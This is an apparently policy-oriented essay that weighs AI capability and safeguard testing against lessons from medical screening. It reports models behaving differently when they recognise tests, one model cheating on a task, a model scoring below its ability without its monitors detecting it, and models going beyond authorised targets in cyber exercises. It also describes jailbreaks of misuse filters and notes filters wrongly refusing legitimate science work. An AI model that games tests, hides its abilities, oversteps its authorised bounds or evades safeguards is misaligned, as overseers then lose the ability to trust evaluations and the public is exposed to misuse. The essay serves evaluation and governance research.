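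Counting how often a model mentions being tested can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6, so a regulator who counted mentions would have concluded that awareness was declining. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition inside the model. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), one such study found them on about 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

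How often models mention being evaluated varies widely with the test. Apollo Research found that Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. When OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its staff, the rate was 9.6%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports extremely few visible mentions in its test environments, but describes this as a minimum.

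It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 recognised tests more than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found little effect when reasoning models said they were being tested. Later evidence suggests a larger effect. In November, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cited a finding in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card that internal signs of test awareness appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The system card gives little information about which way the choices shifted.

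*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, so the result is tentative.

All of this bears more on tests of how a model behaves than on tests of what it can do. A model that behaves well because it is being watched makes a behavioural test worthless, but it may still solve every problem in a capability test. Capability tests can fail because models can score below their ability. OpenAI reports that Astra can do this when told to, without being detected by its monitors. None of these studies found a released model hiding a dangerous capability unprompted, though most did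 not test for that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the limits of testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden capability exists.

### The assumptions behind a negative result

Calling a model safe because it failed a dangerous-capability test requires several assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out three that apply to existing models. Evaluators must have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm. Failure at the test task must imply failure at the dangerous task. The evaluators must also have brought out the model's full ability, or at least as much of it as an attacker could.

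Later evidence counts against the second assumption. Astra passed all but one of the tests for High biological capability, and on that one it scored 45% against a threshold of 54%. An evaluator who had used only that test would have cleared Astra. In a cyber test, Astra failed to build a working exploit from the flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw and used it to take over the program. A test that blocked that route would have recorded a failure, even though an attacker using Astra would have had a working exploit.

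AISI's results show that the third assumption is false for cyber tests on ordinary budgets. It is more defensible when the evaluators have a large budget and a model without safeguards, and the attacker they have in mind has neither. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse under such conditions. They see no comparable way to rule out harm from a system acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester knew how to bring out.

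Predicting what the next model can do takes further assumptions. Evaluators look for precursors, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and they rely on having enough time to react in between. The record for cybersecurity is moderately encouraging. OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 High in March 2026 and Astra Critical in September, so the lower level came first, giving about six months' warning. But the last increase in ability was large. In a test of breaking out of restricted software environments, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one of 22 targets and Astra on ten.

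Forecasts also assume that evaluators track everything that raises capability and can extrapolate from it. Training compute doesn't account for much of what raises capability, as the cheap open-weight models show. The extrapolation also depends on how models are tested. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in cyber horizons is about 60% steeper when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator who planned from the 2.5-million-token trend would expect models to reach the next threshold later than they actually would.

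### Risks nobody thought to test for

The Hugging Face break-in publicly showed that the first assumption, that evaluators have thought of everything, was wrong. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

A perfect score on a test built from the last incident is weak evidence about the next one. AISI built a related test, based on cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. In simulated cyber exercises with internet access apparently left on, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly forbade it. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, so it might act differently in a real one. Still, two reasonable tests of nearly the same fault gave failure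 rates of 0% and 12%.

Like some tests of behaviour, a screening mandate that names a few capabilities will not find a danger outside its list. Lengthening the list would produce more false alarms, so it would be better to give assessors some paid time for open-ended exploration and require developers to report surprises. Surprises of this kind led Anthropic to raise its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cyber evaluations came to light.

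### When a pass does harm

A dangerous model that passes the test is worse than an untested one if people become less careful because it passed. The size of this problem depends on the test's sensitivity. In the earlier example of 100 frontier models, where sensitivity was 80%, a cleared model had a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If sensitivity were 40%, that chance would be 6.9%, and anyone who still assumed 2.4% would be badly overconfident.

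Suppose the safeguard averts half the harm from each flagged model and false alarms do not reduce safety. With 80% sensitivity, relaxed precautions would have to triple the expected harm from each missed model before screening increased total harm. With 40% sensitivity, an increase of one third would be enough. No good measurements exist of how much developers or customers relax their precautions, so an insensitive test could plausibly do net harm.

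The usual reply is that an imperfect test is still better than none if its limits are stated with the result. Barnett and Thiergart largely agree. They want evaluations to go ahead even when nobody can justify the assumptions, as long as nobody cites the results as proof of safety. Apollo Research roughly followed this practice with Astra. It had three days for testing and saw frequent test awareness, so it advised that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

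This reply is convincing when the finding states the test's limits. A medical laboratory that finds no virus can report the smallest amount its assay would have detected. An AI assessor could report that a model failed to complete eight-hour cyber tasks with 50 million tokens and refusals removed, and that its score was still rising when the test stopped. Whether the score was still rising matters most, because a score that has levelled off is much better evidence of a real limit on the model's ability. The reply is weaker when the test's limits are in an appendix and the developer's customers see only the word "passed".

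Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators halt development when a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests. They acknowledge that nobody can yet justify some of these assumptions for systems that act autonomously, so enforcing this rule strictly would stop nearly all frontier work, regardless of the test results. Their requirement that developers publish their assumptions and let outside experts review them is useful even without the halt. A regulator could add a simpler rule that a positive result can trigger new precautions, but a negative result never permits a developer to drop precautions it would have taken without the test.

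## Safeguard tests and forecasts of whether a response would work

A capability test doesn't prevent harm by itself, which is why Wilson and Jungner's second principle requires an accepted treatment. The net-benefit formula represents that treatment by E, the share of the expected harm that a response averts. For a dangerous AI model, the possible responses are to filter its answers, restrict who can use it, delay its release, withdraw it, protect its weights from theft, or prepare the people who would have to defend against it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey from a research centre on AI governance, also counts testing before release as a safeguard, but mainly because the results help developers choose other safeguards.

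Researchers have tested filters much more thoroughly than any other response. Developers' plans for treating risks are often vague. Stelling and colleagues scored this part of companies' safety frameworks, and the median company got 21%. They found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. A public health screening committee would be unlikely to approve screening for a disease that had no treatment yet.

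### Misuse filters and wrongful refusals

A misuse filter is usually a second AI system that reads a conversation and stops it if the model seems to be helping with, for example, a biological weapon. Anthropic trains its filters on artificial examples based on written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations (about 19 more refusals) and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

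*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of this earlier filter with three newer designs. Anthropic offered bounties for finding a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a field. The testers had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

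| Filter | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Real queries flagged | Computing, relative to the earlier filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filter | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Single filter that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final filter | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

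The final filter tests in two stages, much as a blood laboratory does. A first check that takes very little compute examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a slower classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Anthropic ran the filter silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it flagged one query in 2,000.

Cunningham and colleagues compare that rate with the 0.38% in the first paper, a fall of almost seven eighths. But their own version of the earlier filter flagged only 0.073% of real queries, so the like-for-like improvement is probably closer to a third. The saving in computing is much larger, which matters for a mandate because a smaller company could afford to run the filter.

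The improvement in security is less certain than it appears in the table. At the earlier filter's flaw rate, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final filter may well be better, but it had the least testing of the four.

The 0.05% figure may overstate the rate of wrongful refusals, because some of the flagged queries may have been real attempts at misuse. But it is an average over all users, and the rate for biologists could be much higher. If they sent 1% of all queries and every flag fell on them, the filter would stop one in 20 of their questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the first check, which uses little compute, flagged more harmless scientific requests when used alone than the other classifiers did. A filter can block much of specialists' work while most customers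 notice nothing, as when Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions in June 2026. A regulator should therefore ask for the refusal rate among people who do legitimate work in the field.

### How much effort it takes to defeat a filter

AISI tested the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its experts got past the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. They needed more than seven hours and a new attack to get past the second, roughly 40 times as long. Even so, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by December 2025.

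Seven hours is little time for a group willing to spend a year on a weapon. Amateurs would face a greater obstacle, because AISI expects them to need far longer than its experts. The developer of a hosted model can also fix a weakness after learning of it, so an attacker may have to start again halfway through a project.

Getting past a filter sometimes makes the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues used two evasion methods on Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science exam fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. But AISI's jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so it would be unwise to count on this loss of accuracy.

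Measuring security in expert hours also assumes that experts do the work by hand. Skilled outside testers used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter in the table. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for producing such attacks against the best-defended systems. If software can do most of the searching, an amateur may need only an afternoon of computing to break a filter that once took an expert seven hours. Regulators who set a minimum standard in hours would have to keep revising it.

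Filters probably work better in biology than in cybersecurity. AISI often found safeguards much easier to bypass outside biology, and suggests that developers can defend a topic more easily when it has few harmless uses. In cybersecurity, people repairing a flaw ask many of the same questions as people who want to exploit it. People who want to misuse a model for hacking are also more likely to have the skills to defeat its filter. A filter's E is therefore probably highest for amateurs who want help with biology and lowest for experienced cybercriminals. Unfortunately, the evidence of dangerous capability is strongest in cybersecurity.

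Some attackers blocked by a filter will use another model. If the filter blocks 90% of attackers and half of those switch to an unfiltered model that is just as good, E is 45%. One company's filters are much more effective when its competitors have them too, which is one of the better arguments for a common legal requirement.

More capable models aren't automatically better protected. AISI compared models' scores on a science exam with how well they resisted attack, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work developers put into their defences, which a law could change.

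A good biology filter costs little and rarely bothers the average user, so it is worth putting on every frontier model. Evaluators could then spend most of their time trying to defeat these filters and less time confirming that each new flagship model has knowledge of virology.

### Restricted access and Project Glasswing

A developer can also restrict a model to selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release and offered it to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had a head start of about two months.

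AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it. The best evidence that Glasswing made good use of the buffer is the rise in serious software flaws that Epoch AI counted that spring. Free use of the model makes this rise poor evidence about the model's skill, but that free use was part of the programme, so the rise is better evidence about the programme.

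However, finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which is how GLM-5.3 could build attacks from Firefox's security fixes. Glasswing probably helped organizations that update within days, but it may have left a hospital that updates its equipment once a year slightly worse off.

Restricting access to a model comes too late once attackers have an equally capable one from elsewhere. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, so two months of private access used up between a quarter and a half of that lead. A longer restriction would have given defenders more time, but it would also have kept the model for longer from small companies and volunteers who maintain important software and were not on the list.

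Some developers of specialised AI tools for biology publish a description of the tool but withhold the tool itself or parts of the method. Withholding works only while others can't rebuild the tool. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built with SecureBio, of whether coding agents can re-create such tools from limited public information. As agents improve, developers who withhold a tool will also have to withhold more of the science behind it, which will increasingly hinder honest researchers.

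### Delayed release

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several delays that are easy to confuse. One postponed the training of the company's next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this delay was not a reaction to any specific incident. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) confirms that the company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model for a time.

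The release pause is the most relevant to screening. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In public health terms, this amounts to a developer admitting that its treatment was not ready. Anthropic had an interest in saying so because it benefits from a reputation for caution, but the statement was also expensive, coming less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

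The same company had described its filter in January as practical and effective. Both statements can be true, because a filter that would satisfy a regulator for one generation of models may be too weak for the next, when a single successful evasion gives the attacker access to a more capable model. A safeguard that counts as an accepted treatment for an AI capability therefore needs retesting about as often as the models do.

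Anthropic seems to have followed the kind of rule Stelling and colleagues recommend, in which a stated level of capability requires a stated level of protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, found that nine of 12 companies' policies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. But outsiders can't check what standard Anthropic's filters failed to meet, or predict when the company will decide that they pass. A law requiring developers to publish such a standard would be easier to write than one requiring them to meet a particular figure.

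A delay prevents nearly all misuse by outside customers while it lasts, so its E for that kind of harm is close to 100% during that time. Afterwards, its only benefit is whatever people did with the time. A delay can't prevent accidents in the developer's own tests, like the break-in at Hugging Face, and it deprives defenders of the model unless the developer gives them early access. It comes too late when an open-weight model or a less careful competitor already offers the same ability.

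For that last reason, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, does not rely on voluntary action. He considers stopping AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants legislation to slow frontier AI development. Ortutay reports that this would include blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. If all the leading developers had to wait, customers could not get the capability by switching to a competitor, but developers outside the law's reach would still be catching up.

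### Withdrawal and weight security

A developer that discovers a danger after release can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic had to do with two models in June 2026. This stops further use through the developer's own service but can't recover anything users have already saved. Withdrawal should therefore work best against slow projects, such as a weapon that requires months of advice, and worst against attacks that need the model only once, such as to write a working exploit.

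Withdrawal also depends on someone noticing the danger. Records of cyberattacks rarely identify the AI model used, so a developer could easily learn too late, or never, that its model was involved. If a harm is rare and severe, there might be no clear sign of the danger before the catastrophe happens.

All these responses depend on the developer controlling the only copy of the weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filter, ignore the access list and keep using the model after the developer withdraws it. In 11 of the 12 policies that METR compared, developers promise some form of weight security to guard against such theft.

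There is much less public evidence on whether those measures work. Anthropic counted attempts and flaws when it tested its filters, but developers rarely publish anything comparable about attempts to steal their weights, understandably. A company might not know that someone had copied its weights. Embedded inspectors could check the defences and report a rough grade without giving details to attackers, which would be better than relying on developers' promises.

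Developers have to secure a model's weights before the screening result is known, because a test just before release may find a dangerous model that thieves could have copied weeks earlier. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, calls for suitable security during the development of a model with High capability, and for safeguards during the development of one with Critical capability. Every other response is also less effective if the weights are stolen, which is a further reason to require good security of every frontier developer without waiting for a failed test.

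### Preparing defenders

Defenders can prepare for a capability whichever model the attacker uses. In biology, the clearest example is screening by companies that make DNA to order. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested whether four recently improved screening programs could recognise AI-altered versions of worrying proteins in short stretches of DNA. Two reliably detected them in stretches as short as 50 letters, a stricter standard than the American framework requires. The other two did better than they had before their upgrades.

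The result is encouraging about the software, but it doesn't cover companies that don't use it, and a customer refused by one company can try another. Horvitz also argues that developers urgently need methods that rely less on comparing sequences, because AI may keep producing variants that current tools don't recognise. Order screening is therefore another treatment that needs regular updating.

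Britain's cyber agency recommends ordinary good security practice, which doesn't depend on anyone having tested a particular model. Capability screening can still help defenders prepare more efficiently by showing which attacks are about to become cheap and roughly how many months remain before they do. Even a publication-only mandate like the Massachusetts provision therefore has some value. Software companies and DNA suppliers would act on the findings, provided the reports were specific enough to be useful to them without helping attackers.

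Preparation is slow. Four months' warning is useful for repairing software, less useful for replacing old hospital equipment, and not nearly enough for building new vaccine factories.

### After the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, restrict who uses it or protect the weights from theft. Users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any separate filter. AISI points out that the developer also can't fix a weakness in copies it no longer hosts. Preparing defenders is the only one of the six responses that still works.

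A positive result after an open-weight release therefore serves mostly to warn other people. Before release, the developer can keep the model closed, or offer it through its own servers for a while and publish the weights once defenders have caught up. The second option amounts to Project Glasswing followed by an open release. It would preserve most of the benefits of openness, but researchers would have to wait for them.

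Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls this one of the most promising safeguards for open weights and notes that some developers have cited it as a reason release is acceptable. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested it by training several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The best earlier safeguards had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. According to the University of Oxford (2025), a filtered model withstood 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, of retraining on up to 25,000 papers about subjects related to biological threats, and was more than ten times as resistant as models protected by earlier methods.

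This was a large improvement, but from a very low starting point. Retraining a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. An H100, a common data-centre chip, could do that in about nine hours at 40% of its rated speed. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the attack that the safeguard withstood would have cost less than $30. A larger model would cost more to retrain, and an attacker would also need the right papers to train it on, but the result doesn't show that the safeguard would stop an attacker with a few thousand dollars.

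Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at three tasks involving viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect people, while their performance on other proteins hardly changed. The effect was stronger in larger models. But retraining on the missing virus families restored the lost ability, and for the largest models this cost about $80 in computing.

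The two studies conflict less than they appear to. One found that filtering withstood an attack costing roughly $30 on a language model, and the other found that it failed against an $80 attack on a protein model. Filtered knowledge may be harder to restore in language models, because practical knowledge of biology is more varied than a set of sequences. Testing this would require a much more expensive attack on a filtered language model. A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt, without retraining the model.

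Another drawback of filtering as a response to screening is that it must happen before training. If a finished model tests positive, the developer can apply the filter only by training a new model. Filtering is therefore closer to vaccination than to treatment. A mandate could require it for all large open-weight models, or give developers credit for it when setting the level of a test, but once a finished model tests positive, the only choice is between withholding the weights and accepting the risk. Withholding them has serious downsides, so a regulator would want good evidence that the result was correct.

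### Experts' forecasts of biological risk

No experiment can measure how much all these responses together would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. The largest such study for biology is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025. In it, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who had good records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028.

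The median expert put this at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a leading team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The panel considered safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert's estimate in that scenario was 1.25%, and it fell to 0.4% with two sets of measures in place. If these estimates are right, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added and save at least 850 lives a year on average (0.85% of 100,000). Comparing the 1.5% from the first scenario with the 0.4% from the second would exaggerate the effect.

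One set of measures combined safeguards against jailbreaks with a requirement that frontier models have closed weights. The other was a legal duty on DNA companies in major economies to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% forecast therefore applies to a world without frontier open-weight models and with compulsory DNA screening, and neither condition held in late 2026. The study supports using the measures together, and gives no reason to expect the same benefit from filters on a few companies' models. Capability screening was not one of the measures, so it would deserve credit only for safeguards that developers or governments would not otherwise have adopted.

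Most of the panel did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The risk may now be lower than the 1.5% a year that the panel's forecasts imply, because people who thought the test so difficult may also have thought that passing it meant more than it does. Active Site's laboratory trial suggests that passing was a weaker sign of danger than they assumed.

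The institute's later forecasts about that trial support the same conclusion. The later forecasters expected that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only double the risk, whereas the earlier panel had expected an exam result to raise it fivefold. The forecasters and questions differed, and the later group may already have included high exam scores in their starting estimates. If they had not, the 1.5% figure looks too high.

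A conditional forecast is also weaker evidence of cause than a trial. Governments that make DNA screening compulsory are probably more careful about biology in general, and experts who imagined that scenario may have lowered their estimates partly for that reason. The published medians don't show how much of the fall came from each measure, so a regulator can't use them to choose between stricter filters and stricter checks on DNA.

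Ten years without such an epidemic would barely help anyone decide whether the true risk was 1.5% or 0.3% a year, or whether the safeguards had worked. The chance of no such epidemic in ten years would be 86% at the higher risk and 97% at the lower, so that outcome would be only about 1.13 times as likely under the lower figure.

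## Outcome studies and cases of harm from screening

Human-caused epidemics are so rare that counting them can't show whether safeguards work. Doctors can usually count the deaths that medical screening is meant to prevent, and screening committees insist on this count because some programmes with good tests for treatable diseases have saved no lives. In the best-documented failures, other measures of success had looked excellent.

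### Infant neuroblastoma

Neuroblastoma, the most common solid childhood tumour outside the skull, seemed ideal for screening. Woods (2021), in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*, explains that about 90% of patients with symptoms have raised levels of certain chemicals in their urine, and that doctors cure about 90% of children diagnosed before 18 months. Japanese doctors began testing babies in Kyoto in 1973, and the programme went national in the mid-1980s. Katanoda (2016), in *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*, cites a 1984 study in which survival among Kyoto's patients rose from 17.1% to 72.2% after screening began.

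Screening can raise survival figures without any child living longer. Suppose a tumour would cause symptoms at the age of two and death at four. If a urine test finds it at six months, the child survives for three and a half years after diagnosis instead of two. A study of three-year survival would count this as a success, even though the child still dies at four. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias.

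Overdiagnosis can distort survival even more. Some neuroblastomas disappear without treatment, and screening adds the children who have them to the count of survivors. If 17.1% of patients survived before screening, finding two harmless tumours for every one that would have caused symptoms would raise survival to about 72% without preventing any deaths. Better treatment may explain some of the rise in Kyoto, but the survival figures can't show how much.

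Researchers avoid both errors by dividing deaths from the disease by the number of children in the population, not just the number diagnosed. Finding a tumour earlier changes that rate only if it prevents a death, and finding a harmless tumour doesn't change it. Doctors in Quebec screened infants from 1989 to 1994, and doctors in six of Germany's 16 states did so from 1995 to 2000. According to *Population Screening for Cancer in High-Income Settings*, small tumours became three to four times as common where doctors screened, but advanced tumours were as common as before. Deaths fell no faster than in areas with little screening, so the test was mostly finding tumours that would not have killed anyone.

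The comparison with unscreened areas was essential because changes over time within a screened area can mislead. *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma* found that neuroblastoma deaths among children under five in Osaka were lower while laboratories used an accurate version of the test than before screening began. Deaths stayed lower after screening stopped, so the drop may not have been a benefit of screening. Recorded deaths had been higher during an earlier period of screening with a cruder test, possibly because screening made doctors more likely to attribute a death to neuroblastoma.

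According to *Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality*, Japan's government halted its national neuroblastoma screening programme in 2003 because of possible overdiagnosis and a lack of evidence that it reduced deaths. Around 90% of families were taking part by then, which left few unscreened children for comparison. The programme would have been much easier to study before it covered nearly everyone.

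### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea never included thyroid cancer in the national screening programme it launched in 1999, but cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid became routine. By 2011 the rate of diagnosis was 15 times the 1993 rate, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports that diagnoses rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 in 2015 as Koreans began to worry about overdiagnosis. The death rate hardly changed as diagnoses rose and then fell.

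Regional and income differences make it unlikely that a real epidemic coincided with better scans. *A decade of thyroidology* describes a study by Ahn and colleagues, who found more diagnoses in regions that screened more, while deaths stayed low and unchanged. Richer Koreans had more scans, more diagnoses and more complications from surgery, yet poorer Koreans were more likely to die of thyroid cancer. For lung cancer and stroke, which the researchers used as a check, richer people had fewer cases and fewer deaths.

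However, *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* later found that mortality was lowest in 2013 and then rose significantly until 2018, and it raises the possibility that doctors had begun to overlook high-risk patients. Part of the rise may instead reflect a change in who was diagnosed. The study followed people with a diagnosis, and when doctors diagnose fewer harmless tumours, the death rate among diagnosed patients rises even if no more people die. But a backlash against excessive testing could also have led to some deaths, so abandoning a bad screen may not be free of risk.

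### A blood test that missed its main target

The NHS-Galleri trial avoided most of these difficulties by assigning people at random. It recruited about 142,000 volunteers aged 50 to 77 in England and gave half of them three yearly blood tests for signs of many cancers. Gibbs (2026), in *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial*, reports that fewer than 0.5% of people without cancer tested positive and that about half of all people who tested positive had cancer. That predictive value is close to the 47% for the imaginary AI test on frontier models. However, only about a third of the people with cancer tested positive.

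The NHS-Galleri researchers had hoped that testing would reduce late-stage (stage 3 and 4) diagnoses of 12 dangerous cancers by 20%. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Grail multicancer early detection test* that the tested group instead had 3% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to NHS-Galleri's *Did the test help find cancer early?*, the tested group had 14% fewer cancers at stage 4, the most advanced, and 16% more at stages 1 and 2. Levin-Scherz notes that the fall at stage 4 was not statistically significant either. In an editorial published with the results, the answer to whether the test was ready for population-wide screening was an unambiguous "no".

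The trial's results may still improve. Late-stage cancers were less common in the second and third rounds of testing, probably because the first round found tumours that had been growing for years, and the researchers are collecting another 12 months of data. The trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths. The researchers had chosen stages 3 and 4 together as the main outcome in advance. Otherwise Grail, which makes the test and paid for the trial, could have advertised the 14% fall and left out the other results.

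Screening can also harm people who are not screened. *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (2026) compared the eight English regions that took part in NHS-Galleri with the 13 that did not. It measured the share of patients with suspected lung, head and neck, or upper digestive cancers who waited more than 28 days to learn whether they had cancer. In the first six months, that share rose from 28.6% to 29.6% in the participating regions and fell from 28.9% to 26.3% in the others. After adjustment, the difference between the two changes was 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.0). It was 4.8 points in the next six months and no longer statistically significant after that.

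Follow-up tests for screened volunteers may have taken appointments from patients who already had symptoms. Similarly, an AI screening mandate that sent every skilled evaluator to routine assessments could delay the investigation of a model that had already caused an incident, particularly in the mandate's first year.

### How an AI mandate could look better than it is

Suppose criminals will start using a new hacking ability in December. Voluntary tests would detect it in September, and mandatory tests in June. A regulator could truthfully announce that mandatory testing had doubled the warning time from three months to six. But if nobody repairs software or installs a safeguard any sooner, the earlier warning prevents no harm, and counting it as a benefit is lead-time bias.

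Overdiagnosis could also make a mandate look more effective than it is. If assessors flag ten models and investigators later link four of them to attacks, 60% of the flagged models have no link to an attack. If the regulator then lowers the threshold and flags 30 more models that nobody would have misused, that share rises to 90%, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed.

Counting flags by company would be just as misleading. Developers that test most thoroughly will find dangerous capabilities most often, so a careful company could look more dangerous than a careless one, much as thyroid cancer looked like a disease of the rich. Investigators might also be quicker to blame an attack on a model that assessors had already flagged, as Osaka's doctors may have been with neuroblastoma. Studies should measure total harm, including harm from untested models.

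Estimating how many AI flags are overdiagnoses requires some idea of what happens without safeguards. The closest equivalent to an untreated group is open-weight models that later match a flagged closed model. If a dangerous capability becomes free to download and no misuse follows for several years, the earlier safeguards on closed models were probably preventing little. Cyberattacks rose in autumn 2026, after open-weight models had caught up with some flagged closed models, which suggests that some of the cyber flags were not overdiagnoses. The lack of known biological attacks is much weaker evidence either way.

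### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a version for selected security partners that had fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source as saying that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The formal letter arrived that evening, and users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

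Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers rather than a systematic evaluation. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

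Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but one outside expert largely agreed. Katie Moussouris, who sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it, and the researchers turned its answers into test scripts through several manual steps.

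Officials described the discovery as much more serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports their view that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A senior official also called Anthropic's response to the problem reckless. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the government had given it no details.

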